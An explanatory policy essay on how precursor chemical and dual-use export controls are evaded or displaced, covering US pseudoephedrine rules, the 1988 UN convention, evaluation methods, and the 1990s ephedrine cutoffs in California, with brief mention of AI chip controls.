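# Evasion and displacement under precursor chemical and dual-use export controls, and what they predict for AI access controls

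## What do these controls restrict, and what is displacement?

An input control is a legal restriction on something people need to cause a harm, such as a chemical, a machine or a service. It is separate from the law against the harmful act itself, which is usually older. For example, making methamphetamine is a crime almost everywhere, and many governments also limit who may buy pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in cold tablets that illegal laboratories use to make the drug. Governments also control the chemicals used to make heroin, cocaine and fentanyl, and the ingredients of nerve agents and mustard gas. The United States also controls the advanced chips on which companies train artificial intelligence (AI). Limits on who may use an AI model are similar but newer.

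*Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, a systematic review of 26 studies by Giommoni, Jepsen and Murray, gives roughly this reasoning for controlling drug precursors: if producers cannot get a key chemical, they make less of the drug, so its price rises, people use less of it, and fewer of them come to harm. Every step can fail. Producers may have another source for the chemical or a method that does without it, or competitors abroad may supply their customers instead.

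Governments restrict the chemicals used to make illegal drugs largely because chemical suppliers are easier to find than clandestine laboratories. A company that makes chemicals by the tonne has an address, a set of accounts and a business to lose. But nearly all of its customers buy for lawful uses. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the US agency that polices both illegal drugs and the lawful trade in their ingredients, wants to deny the chemicals to traffickers while keeping legitimate industry supplied. Most of the complications of chemical control come from trying to do both.

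### From the factory to the medicine cabinet

Pseudoephedrine is a good chemical to follow, because US law now touches it at every stage.

Before factories make any pseudoephedrine, the DEA sets a national ceiling on each year's production and imports, based on its estimate of how much the country needs for medicine, research, industry, lawful exports and reserve stocks. In DEA's *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026), the initial figure for pseudoephedrine for sale was 186,617,466 grams, or nearly 187 tonnes. In November the DEA proposed adjustments to the 2026 figures. Manufacturers and importers then apply for their own quotas. A production quota keeps a surplus from building up, but it doesn't restrict who can buy the chemical.

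The controls on buyers begin with the businesses that handle the chemical in bulk. Under DEA's *Chemical Handler's Manual* (2022), a firm that makes, imports, exports or distributes pseudoephedrine must register with the agency every year. Inspectors visit every new applicant, review its security and procedures, and ask for lists of suppliers and customers. After that, the firm does most of the policing itself. It must verify who is buying and keep a record of each regulated sale for two years, including both parties' names and addresses, the quantity, the method of transfer and the buyer's identification. It must also report to the DEA any order of extraordinary size or with an uncommon method of payment. A company with several branches needs a system that can detect a customer buying a little at each. The DEA also warns that a customer's registration is no proof of good conduct, so a wholesaler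 cannot rely on a registration check alone.

Since 30 September 2006, shops have had to keep pseudoephedrine tablets behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, and each customer has had to show identification and sign a logbook. A shop may sell one customer no more than 3.6 grams a day, and nobody may buy more than 9 grams in 30 days. DEA's *Preventing the Retail Diversion of Pseudoephedrine* converts these limits to 146 tablets in a day or 366 in 30 days at the 30-milligram strength. The 30-day limit allows about twelve tablets a day. The limits are meant to restrict people collecting tablets for a laboratory without affecting someone with a heavy cold.

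Wholesale quantities are far larger than retail ones. One per cent of the 2026 ceiling is about 1.9 tonnes, as much as 200,000 people could buy in a month at the legal maximum. Officials use "diversion" for the movement of a lawfully made good to a forbidden buyer or use, whether the good is a truckload of powder or a packet of tablets, but a rule that stops retail diversion may do nothing to prevent wholesale diversion.

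Some of the chemical is exported instead. A US exporter must declare the shipment to the DEA, which can suspend it, and must make a good-faith inquiry into whether the foreign customer exists, for example through a telephone listing, a trade directory or an embassy's commercial attaché. Many other controlled goods need an export licence, a government's permission to sell abroad, usually to a named buyer. Both systems require an end-user check, which means finding out who will hold the goods and for what purpose. Sellers or officials can do this on paper before the sale, or in person afterwards by visiting to see whether the goods are where the buyer promised. The exporter's inquiry is one of the lighter checks, because it can establish that a company is real but not what it will do with the chemical.

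### Precursors, essential chemicals and dual-use goods

Specialists classify the chemicals by whether they end up in the product. A precursor becomes part of the finished drug or weapon agent, as ephedrine, a close relative of pseudoephedrine, does in methamphetamine. An essential chemical is needed for production but does not become part of the product. Giommoni and colleagues give the example of potassium permanganate, which cocaine makers use as an oxidising agent. Officials usually use "precursor control" to cover both.

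Two newer terms describe chemicals used to get around the lists. A pre-precursor is a less regulated chemical from which a producer can make a controlled precursor. A designer precursor is a chemical created to fall outside the existing lists. It often has no lawful use, so once the authorities notice it, they can easily ban it without affecting lawful buyers.

Most inputs are not like that. A dual-use good is a product or technology with both ordinary and harmful uses. Export-control officials apply the term mainly to things with civilian and military uses, such as a corrosion-resistant vessel that a factory could use to make pesticide or nerve agent, or a chip that a weather bureau or a weapons laboratory could use. Pseudoephedrine is also dual-use under the general definition.

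The 1988 US statute that began modern chemical control covered 12 precursors and eight essential chemicals. The DEA now calls these groups List I and List II, and the number of controlled chemicals has grown to 47. A List I chemical must be "important to the manufacture" of a drug, whereas a List II chemical need only be used by illegal producers. So the lists rank chemicals by how much they matter to making the drug, which is close to the chemist's distinction but not the same.

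### The 1988 convention and its two tables

A buyer can get around one country's rules by shopping abroad. According to the DEA's own history, when US chemical shipments to cocaine-producing countries declined under the 1988 law, suppliers in other parts of the world took over the trade. The international answer to buying abroad was the United Nations Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances, which a conference in Vienna adopted on 19 December 1988. It extended international control to the chemicals, since two older treaties covered only the drugs themselves. *Drug Conventions Scheduling procedures*, a guide from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), explains that the 1961 convention deals with drugs whose effects resemble those of cannabis, cocaine or opium, and that governments added the 1971 convention when newer drugs such as amphetamines appeared.

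Article 12 of the United Nations (1988) convention divides precursor chemicals into two tables. For both, governments must monitor international trade, have companies report suspicious orders, provide for the seizure of chemicals bound for illegal manufacture, and require accurate labels and shipping papers. For Table I chemicals, if an importing country has asked for it, the exporting country must also send notice before a shipment leaves. The notice must give the exporter, the importer, the substance, the quantity, and the expected point of entry and date of dispatch. Each government may choose how to supervise domestic manufacture and distribution.

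The December 2024 edition of the tables (United Nations, 2024) has 28 entries in Table I and eight in Table II, and the Table II entries include common industrial solvents such as acetone and toluene. The two tables do not strictly separate precursors from essential chemicals, since potassium permanganate, an essential chemical, is in Table I.

Adding a chemical to the tables of controlled substances is slow. A government or the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), the independent body that monitors the drug treaties, must first submit a notification. The INCB then assesses how often illegal producers use the chemical, how serious the resulting harm is, and how easily lawful and unlawful users could switch to something else. This last criterion shows that the drafters of the rules expected producers to look for alternatives. The UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs can then list the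 chemical by a two-thirds majority, and the decision takes full effect 180 days after governments receive notice of it. The INCB also keeps a special surveillance list for chemicals outside the tables.

Since 2006 governments have been able to exchange the advance notices through the INCB's online platform. UN News (2026) reports that the platform monitored more than 34,000 planned shipments in 2025 and that over 190 countries and territories took part. Slides from the INCB give a lower count, with registered users in 170 countries and territories. They also report that users had viewed 85 per cent of the roughly 500,000 notices sent since the launch. The remaining notices, about one in seven, could not have prompted anyone to stop a shipment because no one had viewed them.

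Article 12 of the treaty also has a large exemption for pharmaceutical preparations. The article covers bulk pseudoephedrine as a Table I chemical, but not cold tablets that contain it. European Union rules on external trade go further and put medicines containing ephedrine or pseudoephedrine in their own category.

The word "schedule" often causes confusion. In drug law, a schedule is a list of drugs. The United Nations drafters of 1988 followed that usage, using "Schedules" for the psychotropic drugs of the 1971 treaty and "Tables" for precursors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which outlaws chemical weapons, also has schedules, but these include both finished weapon agents and the chemicals for making them. US law also uses the word inconsistently. It classes cold tablets as "scheduled listed chemical products" although, by definition, they are not controlled substances, and it puts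 the fentanyl precursor ANPP, a Table I chemical at the UN, in Schedule II alongside finished drugs.

### Where the harm can go

Displacement occurs when a control causes a harmful activity to move to another supplier, place, method or product. Suppose a gang in a port city makes a stimulant from a chemical it buys at a local wholesaler, and the government begins to require a licence for that chemical.

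- **Supplier:** the gang buys the same chemical from an overseas broker who asks no questions.
- **Place:** it moves the laboratory across the border, where nobody needs a licence, and brings the finished drug back by road.
- **Method:** it keeps the building and the staff but starts from a different chemical, one that is not on the list.
- **Product:** it gives up the stimulant and sells counterfeit sedatives to the same customers.

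These moves show up very differently in the statistics. If the laboratory crosses the border, police find fewer laboratories in the city, even though just as many people take the drug as before. If the method changes, the number of laboratories may stay the same while the danger of fire or poisoning goes up or down. If the gang turns to sedatives, stimulant deaths fall, but any rise in sedative deaths will be missed unless someone checks for it.

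Among real cases, Giommoni and colleagues find geographic displacement well documented for methamphetamine and less so for cocaine and heroin. They find no evidence that people switched to other drugs. That finding deserves some weight because many of the studies tracked heroin, cocaine or marijuana alongside methamphetamine, though none that met the review's standards dealt with fentanyl. The United States has built the entire chain of controls on pseudoephedrine, and the DEA attributes methamphetamine's "widespread availability" there today largely to production in Mexico. Displacement could explain this, but so could Mexican producers beating American ones on price for reasons unrelated to the controls.

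Another distinction is between evasion, in which the forbidden buyer still gets the controlled good, and substitution, in which the buyer does without it. Evasion may involve a false identity, a front company or transshipment, which means sending goods through a third country, sometimes to hide where they are going. A Chinese company that obtains a banned American chip from a foreign reseller has evaded the control, while one that makes do with a Chinese chip has substituted. In the invented case, buying through the obliging broker is evasion, and switching to a new method or product is substitution. The move across the border is harder to classify, because the gang still uses the chemical but buys it where no rule forbids the sale.

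Some real trafficking also falls between evasion and displacement. According to the DEA, after the 1988 statute made ephedrine harder to get, traffickers bought it in over-the-counter capsules and tablets, which the statute did not cover. Congress closed that gap in 1993, and traffickers switched to pseudoephedrine. That switch is plain substitution, but the capsule purchases are harder to classify because the same people got the same molecule through sales outside the rules.

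Evasion and substitution call for largely different remedies. Better checks, inspections and prosecutions can reduce evasion, but against substitution a government can only add the substitutes to the list or accept that the control has only caused a delay. Evasion also tends to show up in sales records, whereas after substitution the suspicious orders stop, just as they would if the control had worked.

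For every control of this kind, from ephedrine to AI chips, we therefore need to ask how often the harm fell and how often it only moved. Counting successes and failures does not answer this. Giommoni and colleagues class 14 of the 37 interventions in their review as effective and 23 as ineffective, but the ineffective group includes both rules on chemicals that producers were not using and rules that cut off a real supply which another soon replaced. The displacement share is the part of the reduction in the controlled channel that is offset by increases elsewhere, so it makes sense to ask for it only where a control has cut something off.

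## How can a fall in harm be told apart from harm that moved?

Suppose a control cuts the flow of a chemical through licensed wholesalers by 60 tonnes a year, while illegal laboratories get 30 tonnes more from smugglers. If G is the reduction in the controlled channel and R is the increase elsewhere, the displacement share is R/G, here 30/60, or one half. A share of 0 means that no supply moved to other channels, a share of 1 means that other channels replaced all of the lost supply, and a share above 1 means that total supply grew. The share is negative if supply elsewhere also falls, as sometimes happens when a crackdown in one town makes dealers in the next town more cautious. Criminologists call this a diffusion of benefits.

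Both G and R should include only changes that the control caused. If smuggling was already growing by 20 tonnes a year, only 10 of the 30 tonnes belong in R, and the share drops to one sixth.

### Harm per unit

Weight is a poor measure of harm when the replacement is more or less dangerous than the original. Suppose a market sells 100 kilograms of a drug a month, and each kilogram causes one hospital admission. After a control, producers make 40 kilograms a month the old way and 30 kilograms by a new method that leaves more poison in the product and causes three admissions per kilogram. The market has shrunk by 30 per cent, and the displacement share is one half. But admissions have risen from 100 to 130 a month (40 from the old product and 90 from the new).

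In general:

change in total harm = (harm per unit elsewhere × R) − (harm per unit in the controlled channel × G)

If harm has moved to several places, the calculation includes a separate term for each. Total harm rises when the displacement share multiplied by the relative harmfulness of the replacement exceeds 1. With a displacement share of one half, the control increases total harm if the replacement is more than twice as harmful as what it replaced.

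The replacement can also be milder. *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) assessed twelve studies by James K. Cunningham's team, which produced much of the evidence on chemical controls. After Mexico restricted pseudoephedrine imports in 2005, treatment admissions for methamphetamine fell by 11 per cent in Texas and 12 per cent in Mexico, though the number of American users did not measurably change. Giommoni suggests that weaker methamphetamine may explain part of the fall in admissions.

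Some harms don't appear in clinical data. In *On Reuter's Contribution to Drug Policy Debate*, a survey of drug-policy scholar Peter Reuter's work, Aziani (2026) points out that dependent users cut back least when prices rise, and that some pay for the more expensive drug through theft or sex work. Combining burglaries and overdoses into one measure of harm requires a value judgment about how many burglaries equal one overdose, which data can't settle.

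### Harm over time

A control's benefit is the difference, added up over time, between the harm that would have occurred without it and the harm that did occur. Suppose a region would have 100 admissions a month without a new rule. The rule halves that number at once, but admissions then climb steadily back to 100 over 18 months. The average reduction is 25 admissions a month, so the rule prevents 450 in total. A rule that prevented ten admissions a month would take 45 months to prevent as many. A control that producers eventually get around may therefore still have been worth having.

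Nobody can observe the second line, which shows how many admissions there would have been without the control. If admissions would have fallen by two a month anyway, the estimated reduction in this example shrinks from 450 admissions to 126. Most disagreement about whether input controls work is about where to draw that line.

### Interrupted time series

Of the 26 studies that Giommoni and colleagues reviewed, 24 drew it with an interrupted time series. The analyst takes a regular count, such as monthly admissions, fits a trend to the months before the rule, and extends it past the starting date. A simple version is:

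Y = a + bt + cA + dA(t − T)

Y is the outcome in month t, T is the month the rule began, and A is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. The first two terms give the expected path. The coefficient c measures the jump and d measures the change in slope, so the gap between the paths in any later month is c + d(t − T). Adding up the monthly gaps gives the area.

Cunningham's team used a more elaborate method, ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average), which accounts for seasons, drift and the tendency of each month's figure to resemble the last. It still assumes that the process behind the numbers would otherwise have continued unchanged, an assumption that fails if something else affected them at about the same time. Giommoni and colleagues judged seven studies to be at high risk of this problem.

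The usual safeguard is a control series, an outcome that the rule should not affect, but good ones are scarce. The 1988 US statute covered chemicals for methamphetamine, heroin and cocaine together, so heroin and cocaine arrests could not be a control for methamphetamine arrests. Marijuana needs no such chemicals, and marijuana arrests in California did not fall when arrests for the other drugs did, which supports the case that the law caused the fall. One Cunningham study compared Oregon and Mississippi with nearby states, but Idaho brought in its own rule at the same time as Oregon, and Florida at the same time as Mississippi.

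Giommoni has a more basic objection to the cocaine and heroin results. Cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from the coca field to an American street, yet the models show US prices and purity changing as soon as a chemical rule takes effect. Cunningham's team replies that producers kept no stocks of the chemicals. That could explain why production stopped quickly, but not why prices and purity changed while cocaine made before the rule was still on its way. Dealers who expected a shortage might have raised prices or diluted their stock early, but this explanation needs evidence that they expected one. Giommoni argues that even a lag of six to twelve months could mean the conclusions need to be re-evaluated.

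The lag determines which event researchers credit for a fall in supply. US cocaine supply dropped sharply from 2007, and Cunningham's team attributes this to a US rule of December 2006 on sodium permanganate, a chemical used in making cocaine. But in July 2006 Colombia appointed a new defence minister, Juan Manuel Santos, who shifted the country's anti-drug effort from destroying crops to disrupting production and trafficking. Cocaine seizures rose by 60 per cent between 2006 and 2009, and laboratory shutdowns by 26 per cent. An interrupted time series can't easily separate the effects of two changes that began five months apart.

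Analysts can also choose a starting date that fits the data, even if they don't mean to. Two of the Cunningham studies date Mexico's restrictions to November 2005, when the import cuts began. A third uses January 2005, when Mexico had only decided to tighten control, and that date coincides with a sharp shift in the series. Giommoni found no proof of manipulation but recommends pre-registration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan beforehand. Rules introduced close together cause a similar problem. Canada introduced three within twelve months, and the models link the first two to rises in US methamphetamine purity of 16 and 14 percentage points, and the third to a fall of 14. It is hard to think of a mechanism that would produce that sequence.

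Giommoni still finds the results on US methamphetamine rules in the 1990s convincing, partly because other researchers corroborated them. That seems right, because the route from chemical to user is much shorter for methamphetamine, so an immediate effect is plausible.

### Difference-in-differences

The other main design compares places. Its basic form, which Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026) describe as well understood in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, uses two groups and two periods. The analyst subtracts the change in a place without the rule from the change in the place with it. If overdoses fall by 30 in the county with the rule and by 5 in its neighbour, the estimated effect of the rule is a fall of 25.

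This comparison depends on parallel trends, the assumption that the gap between the two places would have stayed the same without the rule. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) relaxes that assumption for cases where the gap was already widening or narrowing, by measuring how it was changing before the rule and projecting that change forward. This helps if the old pattern would have continued without the rule, which again nobody can observe.

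Displacement invalidates the design in a different way, by moving harm into the comparison group. In this invented example, overdoses would have fallen by 15 in both counties without any rule, so the parallel trends assumption holds exactly.

| | Before | After | After, had there been no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| County with the rule | 100 | 70 | 85 |
| Neighbouring county | 80 | 75 | 65 |

The rule reduced overdoses by 15 in the first county but pushed 10 into the second, for a net reduction of 5. The method gives an estimate of 25 because it treats the second county's extra overdoses as evidence of what would have happened in the first without the rule. Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, proves that, in general, a spillover onto the comparison group biases the estimate in the opposite direction. The method therefore overstates a rule's benefit when harm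 moves into the comparison area.

The remedy is to sort places into rings by distance from the area the rule covers, for example 0–20, 20–40 and 40–60 miles, estimate the effect on each ring separately, and use only places beyond the rings as the comparison. Two studies of Empowerment Zones, a US programme of business incentives for poor neighbourhoods, show how much the comparison group matters. One compared the zones with distant neighbourhoods that had applied and been turned down, and found that poverty fell significantly. The other compared them with areas within 1,000 feet of a zone and found no significant effect. Benefits that spilled over into those nearby areas would explain the difference.

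The rings work only if the effects fade with distance, but a laboratory that loses its local supplier may buy from another continent. Butts notes that distance can also be measured in steps along a supply chain, which would suit chemicals better than miles. Butts also assumes that nobody reacts before the rule takes effect. A producer who stocks up beforehand violates that assumption and may make the rule look useless for its first few months.

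### Which numbers to trust

The reliability of either design depends on its outcome measure. The table ranks the common measures, starting with those that police activity distorts most. The last column gives the number of studies in the review by Giommoni and colleagues that used each measure. Some studies used several.

| Indicator | If policing increases and harm stays the same | Other weakness | Studies (of 26) |
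|---|---|---|---|
| Drug seizures | Rises | Also rises when more of the drug is flowing | 3 |
| Laboratory counts | Rises | Misses laboratories abroad | 6 |
| Price adjusted for purity | Rises somewhat | Responds to demand as well as supply | 8 (price), 5 (purity) |
| Hospital admissions | Changes little | Depends on access to care and on record-keeping | 10 |
| Deaths | Changes little | Few in number, and sensitive to swings in purity | Counted under hospital admissions |

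Seizures are the worst of these measures. A rise can mean better policing or more drugs, and traffickers make seizures harder to interpret by shipping extra to cover expected losses, which Aziani describes as treating seizures like a tax. If police take a tenth of all shipments, a trafficker must send 111 kilograms for 100 to arrive. If they take a fifth, the trafficker must send 125. Seizures rise from 11 kilograms to 25, but consumers still get 100.

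Another problem with using laboratory counts here is that they measure only G. In some American states, the count fell while prices held steady.

Price is more useful because it reflects supply from every source, including ones the police know nothing about. But it has to be the price per pure gram. If a gram at 50 per cent purity sells for $100, the price per pure gram is $200. If the dealer dilutes it to 25 per cent and still charges $100 a gram, that price doubles to $400. Policing also affects this figure, since dealers charge more when the risk of prison goes up.

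Street price is also a weak indicator of disruption early in the supply chain. In an example from Aziani, a drug's export price doubles from $1,500 to $3,000 a kilogram, which adds only $1.50 to the cost of a gram. A user would hardly notice. So when a study reports that street prices doubled after a chemical rule, as Cunningham's team does for cocaine after 2006, higher production costs can't explain the increase. It must have come from a real shortage or some other cause.

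Hospital admissions and deaths are the most direct measures of harm. Their main defect is that they change with purity as well as with the amount consumed. People used to a weak drug take more of it, and some die when a stronger batch arrives. If a control disrupts supply for a year, deaths could therefore cluster as purity recovers, and a study with a short follow-up would miss them.

### Evasion that nobody detects

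Measurements of displacement are mostly too low. G is easy to measure because licensed firms report their sales. R is harder to measure because it consists of smuggling, theft and purchases through front companies, which the people involved try to hide. Suppose the true values are G = 60 and R = 45, a displacement share of three quarters. If investigators detect a third of the evasion, they measure R as 15 and report a share of one quarter. The better evaders hide, the more successful the control appears. Estimates of how many AI chips smugglers have taken to China face the same difficulty.

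Guesses about the hidden part can be badly wrong. In the early 1970s, government agencies estimated that New York City had 200,000 heroin addicts, each needing $30 a day. Reuter pointed out that to pay for this, they would have had to steal about ten times the value of all the property reported stolen in the city. According to Aziani, the figure stayed in circulation anyway because it helped agencies win funds from Congress.

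Measuring the outcome at the point of use is safer. If a rule on wholesalers reduces overdoses across a country, that reduction is already net of any smuggling into the country, detected or not. But national figures miss any harm that moved abroad. Cunningham's team found that US heroin prices rose by 93 per cent after the 1988 statute's rules took effect, and suggested that the law had hurt production in Mexico and Southeast Asia. American data can't show whether producers there sold less heroin overall or sent more of it to other countries. Twenty of the 26 studies in the review cover only the United States.

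### How often crime moves

Criminologists have tested for displacement far more often than drug researchers have, mostly after measures such as better locks, lighting or extra patrols. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations and concluded that displacement was the exception and, where it did occur, tended to be smaller than the reduction in crime. In 572 separate tests, they found signs of displacement in 146 (26 per cent) and of diffusion of benefits in 152 (27 per cent), according to a guide from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing.

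The near tie between displacement and diffusion comes from the 272 tests of movement between places, which found diffusion in 37 per cent of cases and displacement in 23 per cent. The other 300 tests looked for a switch to different targets, methods, times or types of crime. Together, they found displacement in 28 per cent and diffusion in 17 per cent. Chemical controls often lead to a change of method or supplier, so the second pair of figures is probably the better guide. Both pairs are rough, because the reviewers recorded only whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement. According to the guide, the counts may also be too low, since offenders can move to places with no data or to crimes that are harder to detect.

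Later reviews support the view that policing focused on particular places usually reduces crime rather than just moving it. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) collected 78 tests of concentrated policing, 62 of which showed notable reductions in crime, and found that the benefits were more likely than crime to spread to adjacent areas. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of larger areas, also found that displacement was uncommon.

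The largest single experiment points the other way. In *Place-based interventions at scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) worked with the city of Bogotá to randomly assign 1,919 streets to doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither for eight months. Their best estimate is that reported crimes fell by about 100 on the treated streets but rose by about 800 across the city, which implies some 900 extra crimes elsewhere. Neither change was statistically significant, so the resulting displacement share of nine means very little. The firmer result is that the data appear to rule out a citywide reduction of more than 2 or 3 per cent.

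The Bogotá experiment also shows how easily a smaller study could miss displacement. Nearly 78,000 other streets were within 250 metres of the experimental ones, so 900 extra crimes come to about one for every 87 streets. Earlier experiments typically had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, and some measured displacement only one or two blocks away.

The type of crime mattered too. Property crime rose by an estimated 990 crimes across the city while violent crime fell by 177, a statistically significant difference. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a fight may never happen if it is prevented once, but a thief who is stopped still needs money. They also cite research from Mexico in which drug trafficking moved to neighbouring municipalities after enforcement increased. Drug makers and weapons buyers also still have a motive after they are blocked, so the displacement rate for street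 crime is probably too low a starting estimate for them.

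## Did cutting off bulk ephedrine reduce methamphetamine harm?

Between 1989 and 1997, four federal rules on the wholesale trade in ephedrine and pseudoephedrine gave methamphetamine producers reason to look for new supplies. Each rule left some form of the chemicals uncontrolled, and producers switched to it, in one case within weeks. Even so, methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in California halved in 1995 and took about 18 months to climb back. The evidence that the rules reduced harm is weaker for 1997 and weaker still for 1989.

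### Four rules and what each left out

The first rule exempted tablets and capsules because the companies that sold them over the counter had lobbied Congress. According to DEA's mid-1990s account, *Methamphetamine Situation in the United States*, investigators first found ephedrine tablets at an illegal laboratory within a month of the law's enactment. One mail-order distributor in Pittsburgh diverted more than four tonnes of the tablets to a criminal organisation in southern California.

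The 1993 statute that closed this gap did not cover pseudoephedrine tablets, and their sales rose sharply. The Los Angeles Times article *Illegal Drug Makers Buying Up Sinus Pills From Stores* describes a family who owned three shops near Los Angeles and sold about 37 tonnes of the tablets to methamphetamine dealers between August 1994 and June 1995. A federal prosecutor estimated that this was roughly 100 times the amount manufacturers had sold to the region's hospitals and pharmacies in the same period.

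Two more rules followed. The table gives the dates that James K. Cunningham's team uses for all four rules, along with the change in methamphetamine-related hospital admissions. The admissions figures are Cunningham and Liu's 2003 estimates, as tabulated by Giommoni.

| In force | Newly controlled | Left out | Admissions, California |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1989 | Bulk powder | Tablets and capsules | −35% |
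| August 1995 | Tablets containing only ephedrine | Pseudoephedrine tablets, and ephedrine combined with other medicines | −48% |
| October 1996 | Ephedrine combined with other medicines | Pseudoephedrine tablets | No change |
| October 1997 | Pseudoephedrine products | Blister packs and other small packages | −53% |

The 1996 rule probably failed because large producers made little use of the products it covered. Its failure is useful evidence that the method doesn't show a benefit every time a law takes effect.

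None of the four rules applied to sellers abroad who shipped directly to Mexico. In 1994 customs inspectors at Dallas/Fort Worth airport seized 5.7 tonnes of ephedrine on its way to nonexistent Mexican firms. Investigators linked these shipments, and another seized by Dutch authorities, to more than 70 tonnes of chemicals made by Czech producers and brokered by three Swiss firms. Diversion also continued inside the United States after 1997. DEA's *Operation Mountain Express* (2000) reports the seizure of ten tonnes of pseudoephedrine tablets and more than 140 arrests.

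### The closures of 1995

Between May and December 1995, the DEA seized more than 25 tonnes of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine from three companies supplying illegal laboratories. According to records in one case from this period, a single manufacturer had bought about 191 tonnes of the two chemicals in 17 months. Investigators concluded that most of it had gone to traffickers as tablets. The 191 tonnes slightly exceed the DEA's initial 2026 limit on pseudoephedrine for sale nationwide.

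Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, used an interrupted time series to measure how the loss of ephedrine affected California. They tracked methamphetamine's price and purity, hospital and treatment admissions, drug tests of arrestees, felony methamphetamine arrests, and reported property and violent crime. For several of these measures, they also checked other drugs, which the loss of ephedrine should not have affected.

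The price of methamphetamine rose from about $30 to $100 a gram, and purity fell from 90 per cent to under 20 per cent. Hospital admissions for amphetamines dropped by 50 per cent and treatment admissions by 35 per cent. The share of arrestees testing positive fell by 55 per cent, and felony arrests halved. Hospital admissions for cocaine, heroin and marijuana did not change, so a general shift in drug use or hospital practice is an unlikely explanation.

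The price of methamphetamine returned to its earlier level within four months. Purity, admissions and arrests took about 18 months to get close to their earlier levels, so a study that measured only price would have missed most of the disruption.

If the fall in hospital admissions faded evenly over those 18 months, it averted four and a half months' worth of normal admissions (18 months × an average reduction of 25 per cent). That is probably too low, because methamphetamine use was growing before the closures. The Los Angeles Times cites a study in which amphetamine-related admissions in California rose by 366 per cent in ten years, or about 1.3 per cent a month. If admissions would otherwise have kept rising each month by 1 per cent of their starting level, the closures averted about six months' worth, and admissions were still lower than they would have been when they returned to their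 old level after 18 months.

Crime is the exception, as Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. The *Oregonian* newspaper came to the opposite conclusion. According to a summary of its investigation in Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, crime and addiction fell together in 1995–96 and again in 1998–99, as the price of the drug rose. But crime was falling in most of the United States in those years, so this is weak evidence that the cutoff reduced it. Some users may also have stolen more to pay the higher price, which would have offset any fall in crime by others.

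Much of the replacement supply seems to have come from Mexico. *Methamphetamine suppression and route of administration* (Cunningham, Liu and Muramoto, 2008) examined how people entering treatment in California took the drug. Smoking, which was more common among users of Mexican methamphetamine, fell by 43 per cent after the 1995 rule but rose by 40 per cent from October 1996. Injecting fell by 26 per cent in 1995 and was still lower nine years later. Injecting is riskier than smoking, so the new supply may have done somewhat less harm per user than the old.

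### The rule or the closures?

Cunningham's team attributes California's 1995 improvement to the rule on ephedrine tablets. It estimates that hospital admissions fell by 48 per cent, voluntary treatment admissions by 39 per cent and arrests by 51 per cent. Dobkin and Nicosia estimate falls of 50, 35 and 50 per cent respectively. The two teams are almost certainly measuring the same event, yet Giommoni and colleagues count the rule and the closures separately among their 14 effective interventions. The similar estimates are good evidence that harm fell, but they don't show what caused the fall.

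The dates favour the closures as the explanation for the shortage. Cunningham's team dates the rule to August 1995, but DEA's *Combination Ephedrine and Pseudoephedrine Drug Products Are Being Seized* (2003) dates the record-keeping requirement for ephedrine tablets to April 1994 and describes a dramatic change in laboratories' choice of chemicals shortly afterwards. The family near Los Angeles was selling pseudoephedrine by the tonne that summer. If many producers had already stopped relying on ephedrine tablets, a rule on those tablets is a poor explanation for a shortage in mid-1995. The closures cut off both ephedrine and pseudoephedrine.

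The 1993 statute also made distributors register with the DEA, which may have helped the agency act against the companies. Foreign supply was tightening at about the same time. *Methamphetamine Precursor Chemical Control in the 1990s* (1996), an overview of the DEA's work, reports close cooperation from the Swiss, Czech and Indian governments, and India and the Czech Republic had tightened their export controls. The DEA believed that American tablet companies were not the main source for trafficking organisations operating from Mexico. The closures were still probably the largest cause of the fall, but Czech and Indian export controls may also have contributed.

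### Reuter and Caulkins's doubts

Cunningham and Liu's 2003 paper relied on hospital admissions alone. Peter Reuter and Jonathan Caulkins checked its results against other data in an editorial, *Does precursor regulation make a difference?* (2003), and found mixed support.

The price per pure gram rose from $219 to $250 over nine months in 1989. In the national price series, it did not rise in 1995, and it rose by barely 10 per cent for a single quarter in 1997. Drug tests do suggest that use fell in 1995. In San Diego, 41 per cent of male arrestees tested positive for methamphetamine in 1994 and 29 per cent in 1996. Figures published by Santa Cruz County (1998) show the decline starting in the middle of 1995, from 42 per cent in the first half of the year to about 35 per cent in the second. After the 1997 rule, however, rates fell in only one of five western cities with high rates, San Diego.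 National treatment admissions fell from 48,000 to 41,000 in 1996 but did not fall in 1998.

Another possible explanation for the 1989 decline is a crackdown on cocaine, which the Colombian and US governments began after Colombian traffickers assassinated the country's leading presidential candidate that August. Mentions of cocaine in US emergency department records fell from 29,939 in the third quarter to 22,646 in the fourth. Mentions of heroin and marijuana also fell by about a third by late 1990, and no rule on ephedrine could have caused that. Reuter and Caulkins knew of no full explanation. One visit can produce several mentions, so fewer cocaine cases may have reduced the counts for other drugs too.

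The first two rows below come from their editorial. The other two compare separate estimates of the fall in California's methamphetamine arrests, both of which Giommoni and colleagues report.

| | 1989 | 1995 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National emergency mentions, methamphetamine | −40% | −31% | −33% |
| National emergency mentions, other drugs | −25% | +6% | +4% |
| Arrests, Cunningham and Liu (2005) | −44% | −51% | −60% |
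| Arrests, Ponicki and colleagues (2013) | −21% | −52% | −17% |

Subtracting the second row from the first leaves a fall of 15 percentage points in 1989 and 37 in both 1995 and 1997. On this evidence, the 1997 rule looks as effective as the 1995 rule, and more effective than Reuter and Caulkins allowed. The arrest figures are less favorable to the 1997 rule. The two estimates nearly match for 1995 but are far apart for 1989 and 1997. Ponicki and colleagues found further falls in the year after each of those two rules, but a delay that long is odd for a drug with such a short supply chain.

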